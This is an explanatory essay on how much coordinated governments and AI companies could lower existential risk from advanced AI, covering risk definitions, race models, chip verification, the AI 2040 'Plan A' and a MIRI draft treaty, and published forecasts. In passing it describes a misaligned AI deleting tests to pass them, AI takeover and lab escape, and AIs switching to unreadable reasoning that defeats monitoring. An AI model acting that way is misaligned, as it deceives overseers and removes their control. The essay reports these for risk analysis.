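# How far coordinated institutions could reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and how far arguments may rely on capabilities that do not exist yet

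## What does it mean for institutions to reduce existential risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI permanently ruins humanity's prospects, by killing everyone or in some other way. Governments, AI companies and international bodies could try to lower that chance, separately or together. People who study the subject disagree sharply about how much these efforts would reduce the risk, and differences in how dangerous they think AI is don't fully explain the disagreement.

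Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, both put the chance of disaster at 20% if the world continues on its current course. Ana thinks capable institutions acting together would lower it to 2%, while Ben thinks they would lower it to 18.2%. They agree that AI is dangerous, but Ana expects institutions to reduce the risk by ten times as much as Ben does (18 percentage points against 1.8). Published estimates differ even more. Part of that gap reflects real disagreement about the world, and part arises because people use "risk" for several different probabilities and often don't specify which disasters they are counting.

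### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an irreversible loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. This definition is close to the one the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord counts "unrecoverable collapse" and "unrecoverable dystopia" alongside extinction, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that extinction alone is too narrow a definition, because other outcomes would destroy much of what extinction would. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently.

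It can be hard to tell whether a catastrophe is irreversible, though. If a catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, then, as Greaves notes, someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that a catastrophe had happened, since the regime might yet fall. Any forecast of existential risk therefore includes a judgement about whether the damage would be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that evidence of severe disruption is not by itself evidence of extinction. Because people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, they say, the argument must show why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

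Misaligned takeover is the route to catastrophe that gets most of the attention. It means AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gaining lasting control over humanity's future. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the worry into six steps:

1. Systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power become feasible.
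2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

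Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes a spectrum of AI takeovers. At one end, an AI system escapes from a secure laboratory and seizes control, starting with almost no power. Towards the other end, people have already given AI systems a great deal of power, perhaps including control of the police and the army, so the systems need to seize very little more.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI system to make a piece of software pass its tests, a misaligned system might delete the tests instead of repairing the software. Alignment doesn't prevent every kind of harm, because an aligned system could still help a user who wants to cause a pandemic. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks as four separate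 areas, but forecasts often don't distinguish clearly between them. Ord gives about a 1 in 10 chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe within a century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five things that phrase might cover, from AI systems that ignore their operators' wishes to AI systems that obey a power-hungry operator, and a reader cannot tell which of the five Ord's estimate includes.

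Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it only plays chess. A single system that did better science than the best laboratory and planned better campaigns than the best general would come closer. Misaligned takeover does not strictly require superintelligence. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat the best humans at *some* set of powerful tasks, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

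Coordination means companies or states binding themselves to joint limits, or to joint action, that none would adopt alone. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith models two rival countries using made-up numbers. If your country builds superintelligence and the rival does not, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival gets there first, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. A country sure that its rival will rush has good reason to rush too, since 50% is better than 60% and it would rather win than lose. Yet both would much prefer the 10%, and they could reach it through an agreement under which each holds back as long as the other does. Coordination in this sense differs from a company slowing down alone while it is ahead, which it can do only for as long as its lead lasts.

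### Default, residual and all-things-considered risk

Default risk is the probability of catastrophe if institutions go on roughly as they are. Residual risk is the probability that remains if institutions act well and together. The achievable reduction is default risk minus residual risk. For Ana, it is 18 points.

Neither figure is a forecast of what will happen, because nobody knows which way institutions will go. For a forecast one needs the all-things-considered risk, which averages over the possible responses and gives each a weight according to how likely it is:

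all-things-considered risk = the sum, over all responses, of (chance of the response) × (risk under that response)

Here is an invented case with three responses.

| Response | Chance of the response | Risk under it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions go on roughly as now | 60% | 20% | 12 points |
| Some countries regulate, their rivals do not | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| Major states and companies act well together | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |
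| **All things considered** | 100% | | **15.5%** |

Default risk here is 20% and residual risk is 5%, so the achievable reduction is 15 percentage points. Three people who hold the same view could give "the risk from AI" as 20%, 15.5% and 5%.

The table also shows why a large achievable reduction need not make any one campaign very valuable. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of the third response from 10% to 20% and lowers the chance of the first by the same ten points. The all-things-considered risk falls from 15.5% to 14%. That is only a tenth of the achievable reduction, because the campaign raised the chance of good institutions by only ten percentage points. Suppose instead that researchers halve the risk that remains under the third response, from 5% to 2.5%. Because that response has only a 10% chance, the all-things-considered risk falls by just a quarter of a point. If it had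 an 80% chance, the same research would lower the risk by two points.

Each risk in the third column is an average over how hard the technical problem might be. Carlsmith, in an earlier essay on paths to AI safety, separates how hard the problem is from how competently civilisation responds, and adds up the chance of failure across the possible levels of difficulty. The invented case can be split the same way, supposing a one in five chance that alignment is hard. Under business as usual, the risk is 80% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy, which averages to the 20% in the table. Under joint action, the risk is 21% if it is hard and 1% if it is easy, which averages to 5%. Of the 15 points that institutions could remove, 11.8 come from the hard case. Ana and Ben could disagree without either being confused if one of them thinks the risk in the hard case would stay at 80% whatever anyone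 did. That person would keep the same default risk but see an achievable reduction of only 3.2 points.

The bottom row can be misleading if governments act together mainly after a frightening accident. They would then tend to act in futures where the problem is hard, and those futures may look dangerous even if the action helped a great deal. Residual risk is the risk that would remain if institutions acted well. The weighted sum should use the risk in the futures where events push institutions into acting, which can differ from residual risk. The invented case treats the two as equal for simplicity.

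Estimates can also fall without anybody having made the world safer. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* illustrates the difference with two developments in climate change. Humanity's response to the threat brought carbon emissions below where business as usual would have taken them, which lowered the risk. Separately, climate scientists narrowed the range of warming they considered likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming look less likely than they had feared. In the second case, scientists had learned more about the climate's sensitivity, but nobody had changed it. Similarly, a discovery that alignment is easy would lower every risk estimate in the table, and institutions could claim no credit, except perhaps for having funded the research.

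### Percentage points and proportions

When two policies cost the same, the choice between them should depend on the absolute reduction in risk, not the relative one. Suppose one policy cuts the risk of misaligned takeover from 20% to 10%, and another cuts the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic that ends civilisation from 2% to 0.2%. The pandemic policy removes nine-tenths of its hazard, while the takeover policy removes half. But the takeover policy reduces risk by 10 percentage points and the pandemic policy by 1.8, so over a thousand possible futures the takeover policy averts a hundred catastrophes and the pandemic policy eighteen.

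The relative figure is still useful for comparing forecasters. Suppose a third forecaster, Cara, puts the default risk at 2% and the residual risk at 0.2%. She agrees with Ben that institutions would reduce the risk by 1.8 percentage points, and with Ana that they would remove 90% of it. Cara thinks institutions would be very effective, but the 1.8-point figure alone doesn't show this because she starts from a low default risk. When a single forecaster compares policies for a single hazard, both measures rank the policies the same way, because every policy starts from the same default risk. Reductions are in percentage points from here on unless the text gives a ratio.

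### Will, power and knowledge

Institutions can fail to lower the risk because they do not want to act, they cannot make others comply, or nobody knows what would be safe. A lack of will mostly lowers the chance of a good response, while a lack of power or knowledge leaves the risk high even after a good response has begun.

Carlsmith calls political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint of AI development, though he expects it could change quickly as AI starts to affect people's lives. Even states that sincerely sign an agreement may lack the power to catch a secret violation or to stop a country that never signed. Governments can start building that power, for example by counting chips and training inspectors, years before they decide whether to stop any development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for building the collective ability to restrict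 dangerous AI, up to a halt, for use "if and when there is sufficient political will".

Knowledge covers both how to make a system safe and how to tell whether it is. Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition through a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers carry a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for finding it. They also need the self-control to stand still until the path is clear. Even with perfect self-control, a party without the lamp can only survive while it stands still and will never get through the cave.

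Coordination supplies will and power fairly directly. Many companies and states might slow down if their rivals did, and an agreement lets them act on that willingness, though it can do little to motivate a government that thinks the danger is imaginary. Parties to an agreement can also pool their inspectors and their control over the supply of advanced chips, which gives them a reach that none has alone. Coordination adds to knowledge only indirectly, by giving researchers more time to try to solve alignment. The value of that time depends on how fast they learn.

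Delay also does harm, because people keep dying and other threats to civilisation persist while the world waits for a safe superintelligence that could help. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of this harm, using an annual death rate of about 0.75% and an assumed 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years of delay, but less clearly so for decades. His calculation assumes a pause that works perfectly and has no side effects, so it is of little use for judging any agreement that real governments might sign. A pause that banned all work on advanced AI would also ban much of the alignment research it was meant to allow time for.

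All of these figures, both default and residual, depend on assumptions about what future AI and future safety methods will be able to do. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains that his 1 in 10 figure multiplies a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. This raises a second question, whether anyone may argue from capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. The question applies to Ana's hopes for institutions as much as to the fear of AI that she and Ben share.

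## How would coordination lower the risk from advanced AI?

Carlsmith's example of two rival countries assumed that racing is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to explain why. They built a simple mathematical model in which each developer decides for itself how careful to be, and worked out how much care the developers would end up taking.

### Racing and caution

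In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. If the weaker team takes no precautions, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.5. The stronger team can beat that only by keeping its own safety below 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster more than 90%. If an agreement instead holds both teams at a safety level of 0.9, they score −0.3 and −0.4. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster falls to 10%.

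In the model, the weaker team's recklessness depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so a team that is behind has nothing to lose by taking risks.

If the enmity, e, is 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety level at 0.2. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, which would give it a 10% chance of an outcome worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.1, so the weaker team has no reason to try to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 80%. When the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level always settles at the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Neither team can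 then do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random. If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
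|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their position in the race. A team that doesn't know might be about to win, so it could ruin its own victory by cutting corners on safety. A team that knows it is behind has less to lose, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams lowers the risk in one special case, when capability affects who wins much more than corner-cutting does and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

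The paper therefore suggests that rivals could build trust, merge their projects or agree to be more careful than the equilibrium would make them. But the model doesn't show whether they would keep such an agreement. If both teams agreed to a safety level of 0.9, the weaker one could win by secretly cutting its own to just under 0.8, which would give it nearly an 80% chance of success instead of certain defeat. So an agreement needs some way of catching cheats, and the model doesn't include inspections or penalties.

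The model also assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that teams make their choices once instead of reacting to each other over years. Its biggest simplification here is that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. Real developers may not know how to build a safe superintelligence at any speed, in which case they would not know how to keep a promise to be 90% safe.

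### Four layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, give a wider account that includes the technical problem. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive:

- Scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity (alignment).
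- Some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Catastrophe happens only if all four layers fail, so its probability is the four chances of failure multiplied together. If each layer has a 10% chance of working, the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Raising the ban's chance of working from 10% to 50% lowers the risk to about 36%. If the other three layers each have a 50% chance of working, the same improvement in the ban lowers the risk from about 11% to about 6%. The improvement removes four-ninths of the risk in both cases, which is 29 percentage points for someone pessimistic about the other layers and 5 for someone optimistic about them.

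Whether the layers fail independently makes a large difference to calculations like these. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because Cappelen and colleagues define each chance as the chance that a layer works given that the earlier ones have failed. But the comparison between a ban with a 10% chance of working and one with a 50% chance assumes that the other three chances stay the same.

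The assumption that a ban and monitoring would fail independently could easily be wrong. A government too weak to enforce a ban may also be too weak to monitor AI companies. Suppose each measure works 80% of the time when governments are competent and 20% of the time when they aren't, and that competent and incompetent governments are equally likely. Each measure then works half the time overall, and treating them as independent would put the chance that both fail at 25%. The actual figure is 34%, because incompetent government makes both measures more likely to fail.

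One layer of protection can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is hurt, so no ban follows, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, since an accident might have led to a ban. They don't claim that any particular accident should be allowed to happen. The scenario supports their conclusion only if the accident would have led to a lasting ban.

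The ban in their account must also protect humanity for thousands of years, so they would count a ten-year pause as a failed ban. A pause could still help a great deal by strengthening the other layers. If it gave researchers time to raise alignment's chance of working from 10% to 50%, the risk would fall from 66% to 36%, as it would if the ban's chance of working rose by the same amount. If detection's chance also rose to 50%, the risk would fall to about 20%.

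### Why verification starts with chips

Governments that distrust each other will want verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are keeping an agreement. Most proposals focus on compute (the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the processing those chips do) because inspectors can count chips but cannot inspect a rival's ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons why this is practical: compute is measurable, for example in operations per second, and only a few companies have enough of it to build the most advanced systems.

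Inspectors would confirm that the data centres a country has declared are doing what it claims, and would look for any that it hasn't declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech way to begin, in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Countries could start this at once if they let the inspectors in. Chips that report their own location would reduce the number of visits needed, but they depend on special mechanisms in the hardware.

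### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's researchers call the scenario Plan A because it is what they recommend, not what they predict.

In the scenario, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it can't slow its own companies down without helping China, so it proposes joint regulation. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They also declare the chips they already have. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, the planners think sales records and the size of data centres would let inspectors find 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips go into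 licensed data centres where each country can check what the other is doing.

In the scenario, all training of new models stops while negotiators work out the rules, but people can keep using existing models. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, describes a halt of about six months in 2029. Training then resumes under four principles, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project set out in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

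1. **Buy time.** The countries prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together, in steps.
2. **Make research transparent.** Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. They keep back the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards.
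3. **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls all the most powerful systems.
4. **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres they built under it.

The last principle deals with a danger that the pause creates. Chip factories keep working during a slowdown, so if the deal broke down after some years, Kokotajlo expects the countries would start racing again with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute. To prevent this, the scenario places each side's new data centres within the other's reach. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes China building in Canada and America building in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its own chips first. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia.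 This assumes that each government would destroy its own expensive chips in the middle of a crisis.

Under the race model, the transparency principle looks like a mistake because it shows every team what the others can do and helps the laggards catch up, and a narrow gap makes the leader drop its precautions. The planners reply that companies now have a strong incentive to find better training methods because they can keep them secret. Much of that incentive would disappear if publication let rivals copy each method immediately.

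*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives an example of how full transparency could make winning the race less valuable. Many current AI systems reason in text that people can read, which makes them easier to monitor. A company might gain an advantage by switching to reasoning that people can't read, and each company has reason to investigate this in case a rival does. Under full transparency, each company would see any rival trying this and would have to share any advantage it found itself. The original race model leaves out this effect because it holds the value of winning fixed. However, a company might still profit from being a few months ahead, and if the deal collapsed, rivals who had caught up with each other would be in a more dangerous race.

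A second drawback of publication is that secret projects can read the research too. The planners guess, very roughly, that 67% of progress in AI methods would leak to such projects under full transparency, against 14% if governments confined researchers to secure sites. They accept the greater leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If only company staff and a few officials understand the systems, nobody else can catch their mistakes.

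In the mid-2030s the countries pause again, this time when AI systems match the top human experts in every field but work faster and more cheaply. Developers don't assume these systems are trustworthy, so they keep them in guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them, and set them to work on alignment. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but Rodriguez and Cox note that the plan lets the pause go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

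All this would require the two governments to agree about hard technical questions for a decade, such as whether a new training method is safe enough to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but contains no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap because both countries might see the same experiment and disagree about whether to raise the ceiling, and counting chips would not resolve that disagreement.

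### The draft agreement to prevent premature superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping much earlier. The draft agreement, published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

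The United States and China would lead the coalition, but the halt would have to be global. Scher and colleagues compare pauses by lead time, the months or years a developer or coalition can spend on safety before rivals catch up. They estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by only those two countries would probably last a couple of years. To gain decades, the coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI, and would pressure those that refused with sanctions or by disrupting dangerous projects.

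The central rule limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The draft counts this in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is strict enough to prevent anyone from training a new model even on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

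A second rule, which makes the first enforceable, bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an advanced Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would take roughly two to four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, depending on the number format. A cheater would therefore have to wait years or use a larger collection of chips, which inspectors and intelligence agencies would be more likely to find.

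Limits on computation alone wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. A model trained at the limit in 2035 could be far more capable than one trained at the same limit in 2025. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and research that could help people evade inspectors. It would enforce these restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

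Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement, the world would give up the benefits of more advanced AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, investors would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. They also acknowledge that the agreement creates some openings for authoritarian governments, though they think it creates fewer than the current course does. Policing research is probably the hardest part for a free society to accept, because a government can't enforce a research ban without asking scientists what they are working on, as it can when counting chips.

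### Why the plans differ

Both plans allow more time to solve alignment. They also remove the fear that a rival will race ahead, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* notes about Plan A. The plans differ on who should use the extra time.

Under Plan A, AI systems do most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough for a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people. The MIRI draft aims to prevent the kind of systems that Plan A relies on. It would halt progress before anyone creates AI that could automate AI research, because its authors fear that such AI would quickly lead to superintelligence.

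The plans also rest on different guesses about how long an agreement can last. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run permanent halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. If so, a halt that leaves the work to human researchers may end before they solve the problem. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the planners as saying that people should prefer an indefinite halt if they think the deal would be stable and that more capable AI would either add little to safety or add more danger than help.

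Which plan is better depends on how long a halt could last and how likely Plan A is to lose control of the expert-level systems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Plan A carries a 10% chance of losing control of those systems during the pause and, if control is kept, a 60% chance of solving alignment in time. It then succeeds 54% of the time. A halt that avoids those systems but collapses after ten years might give human researchers only a 30% chance. If the halt could last forty years and raise their chance to 70%, it would be the better plan. Even a ten-year halt would be better if Plan A's chance of losing control were 60%, since Plan A would then succeed only 24% of the time.

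Plan A and the MIRI draft have opposite policies on research because they also disagree about where progress comes from. Plan A would publish new methods because it expects that turning them into dangerous systems will still take huge data centres, which inspectors can watch. If a published method made it possible to build such systems on modest hardware, inspectors could not detect the work. The MIRI draft guards against this by restricting the research itself, which would slow useful work and give officials power over what scientists may study.

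Governments could start before settling all this. Both plans begin with a halt, and both need governments to find existing chips, track new ones and let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues include a version of their agreement that countries could adopt in stages. Governments would choose between the plans later, when they have to decide whether to allow the next large training run.

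## How much reduction do forecasters think is achievable?

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at one in six. In that estimate, he had already allowed for people recognising the danger and responding seriously. He thought the risk would be about twice as high, or one in three, under business as usual, and far lower than one in six if humanity acted well.

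These figures imply that Ord expects quite a lot from institutions. Suppose a good response would leave a risk of 1% (an invented number). If that response and business as usual were equally likely, the average risk would be about 17%, which matches Ord's one in six. The achievable reduction would be about 32 points, and the one-in-six figure would already include half of it.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, the largest item in his total, also already includes some of the benefit of good institutions. Anyone who treats it as the default risk and then subtracts that benefit counts part of it twice. Doubling the estimate to get the default risk would also be a guess, because Ord's doubling applies to the total, and some hazards may respond to effort more than others.

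### Greenblatt's five levels of effort

It is easier to see what a forecaster expects from institutions if they estimate the risk under each response separately. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, did this in October 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked five situations by how much political will there is, which largely determines how much time developers have for safety work:

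- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work.
- Plan C: the leading AI company spends its own lead, of two to nine months, on the problem.
- Plan D: a small team inside a company works on the risk with limited compute and little support from the rest of the company.
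- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, a difference of 68 points.

A few months is unlikely to be enough for people to finish the alignment research themselves, so under Plan C the company would try to hand the work over quickly to AI systems that seem trustworthy enough to continue it. Greenblatt thinks this handoff might be "janky".

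Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, even though these numbers might seem to favor Plan A, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal. The reasoning depends on how likely each situation is, because research that improves an unlikely situation does little to reduce the all-things-considered risk.

### The AI 2040 estimates

*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote with Eli Lifland and four others, appeared nine months later. Lifland's supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, estimates what would happen if the United States attempted each of several plans from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports the figures below. The two outcome columns show Lifland's medians across better and worse ways of carrying out each plan. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the authors give for the plan happening.

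| Plan | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland's forecasts imply a 28% risk of takeover under the verified slowdown and 75% under the race, so the achievable reduction is 47 percentage points. All five authors consider the race the most likely outcome, but the AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for".

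The plan letters don't mean quite the same thing in the two documents, which makes it easy to compare the wrong figures:

| Letter | Greenblatt in 2025 | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| A | International cooperation, about ten years | Verified slowdown, about ten years |
| B | US government secures one to three years | United States sabotages China's programme |
| C | Leading company spends two to nine months | Leading company spends at least a month |
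| D | Small team with limited compute | Race, with at least 1% of resources on safety |
| E | Almost no effort | Race, with less than 1% on safety |

Both documents include a 75% risk estimate, but Greenblatt's is for Plan E, in which almost nobody works on safety, while Lifland's is for Plan D, in which companies race but still do some safety work. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D in *AI 2040* is 45%, which is closer to a default risk than his 75% because AI companies already have safety teams. Measured from 45%, his 7% estimate for strong cooperation would mean an achievable reduction of 38 points, not 68. He thinks the other 30 points would come from a modest safety effort instead of almost none, which doesn't require a treaty.

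Suppose a campaign moves ten percentage points of probability from the race (D) to the verified slowdown. On Lifland's figures, the all-things-considered risk of takeover is 47 points lower in the slowdown than in the race, so the shift reduces overall risk by 4.7 points. It also raises the chance of a great future by 3.2 points. If the campaign only persuades a leading company to use up some of its lead, moving the ten points from D to C, the risk falls by 1.5 points. If they move from D to C+ (domestic regulation), the risk falls by 2 points.

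Plan A's authors give it a 3–15% chance of being adopted, so a ten-point reduction in risk would be a remarkable success. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a range of 5–20%, but for the broader target of Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and he explained why on Lawfare's podcast.

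Weighting the risks in the table by the midpoint of each range of odds, and leaving out the roughly 10% assigned to other outcomes, gives an overall takeover risk of about 61%. This figure is only illustrative, because it combines Lifland's risk estimates with five people's odds. But it suggests that the responses the authors expect would remove about 14 of the 47 percentage points that the best plan in the table could remove.

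Lifland expects an enormous increase in safety work to reduce the risk of takeover surprisingly little. Under the race, he expects safety researchers to have the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips running for a year and to put in 200 researcher-years of work. Under the slowdown, he expects 100 billion chip-years and a million researcher-years. That is 200,000 times as much computation and 5,000 times as much human effort, yet his estimate of the risk falls by a factor of less than three. He must think that extra research has steeply diminishing returns, or that much of the risk comes from things research can't fix, such as regulators approving a dangerous system.

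The slowdown's other main benefit is calendar time. With the slowdown, Lifland expects about six years between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over, compared with about one year in a race.

Another oddity is that, even under Plan A, avoiding takeover is 30 percentage points more likely than a great future. The futures that make up this difference might include a dictatorship that uses obedient AI to stay in power. If every future that falls short of "great" counted as an existential catastrophe, the risk would be 58% under the slowdown and 90% under the race, and the achievable reduction would be 32 points instead of 47. On Lifland's view, the true figures probably lie between those from counting only takeover and those from counting every future that falls short of "great", since a future can be disappointing without losing most of humanity's potential.

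Plan B, which involves sabotaging China, is estimated to do five points better than domestic regulation at avoiding takeover, but no better at reaching a great future. The authors worry that sabotage would escalate into war and that a single American project, ultimately under the president's control, would concentrate power, and an estimate of takeover risk alone doesn't include either danger.

80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even under Plan A, while Lifland's estimate implies a 28% chance of misaligned takeover. Greater optimism about the plan can't fully explain Kokotajlo's lower figure. According to Hamamoto, the individual authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A range from 70% to 81%, so if Kokotajlo's is among them, his estimate of takeover risk is at least 19%.

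The two figures may describe different events. AI systems could take control and still leave people alive and fairly well off, and Kokotajlo might not call that total catastrophe. The figures may also rest on different assumptions about how well the plan goes, since Lifland averages over good and bad implementations, whereas Kokotajlo's confidence in the interview applies "if we do Plan A really well". A figure given in conversation can also easily be several points away from the one the same person would write down.

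Kokotajlo's evidence besides intuition comes from about 100 tabletop exercises his group has run, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In most of them, the players start a few months before AI research becomes automated and do what they think their characters would do. About ten instead start with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says those games have gone much better on average, although a couple still went horribly wrong.

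This is weak evidence about the size of the reduction. The person playing the AI decides whether the AI is aligned, so the game can't show how hard alignment is. Starting with an agreement in place also skips the hardest diplomatic step. The games are more informative about human behaviour. In the ordinary games, for example, leaders often decided to shut everything down after a frightening incident, but usually too late.

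### When there is little risk to remove

Forecasters outside this circle often start from much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions) and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular dangers. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023):

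| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

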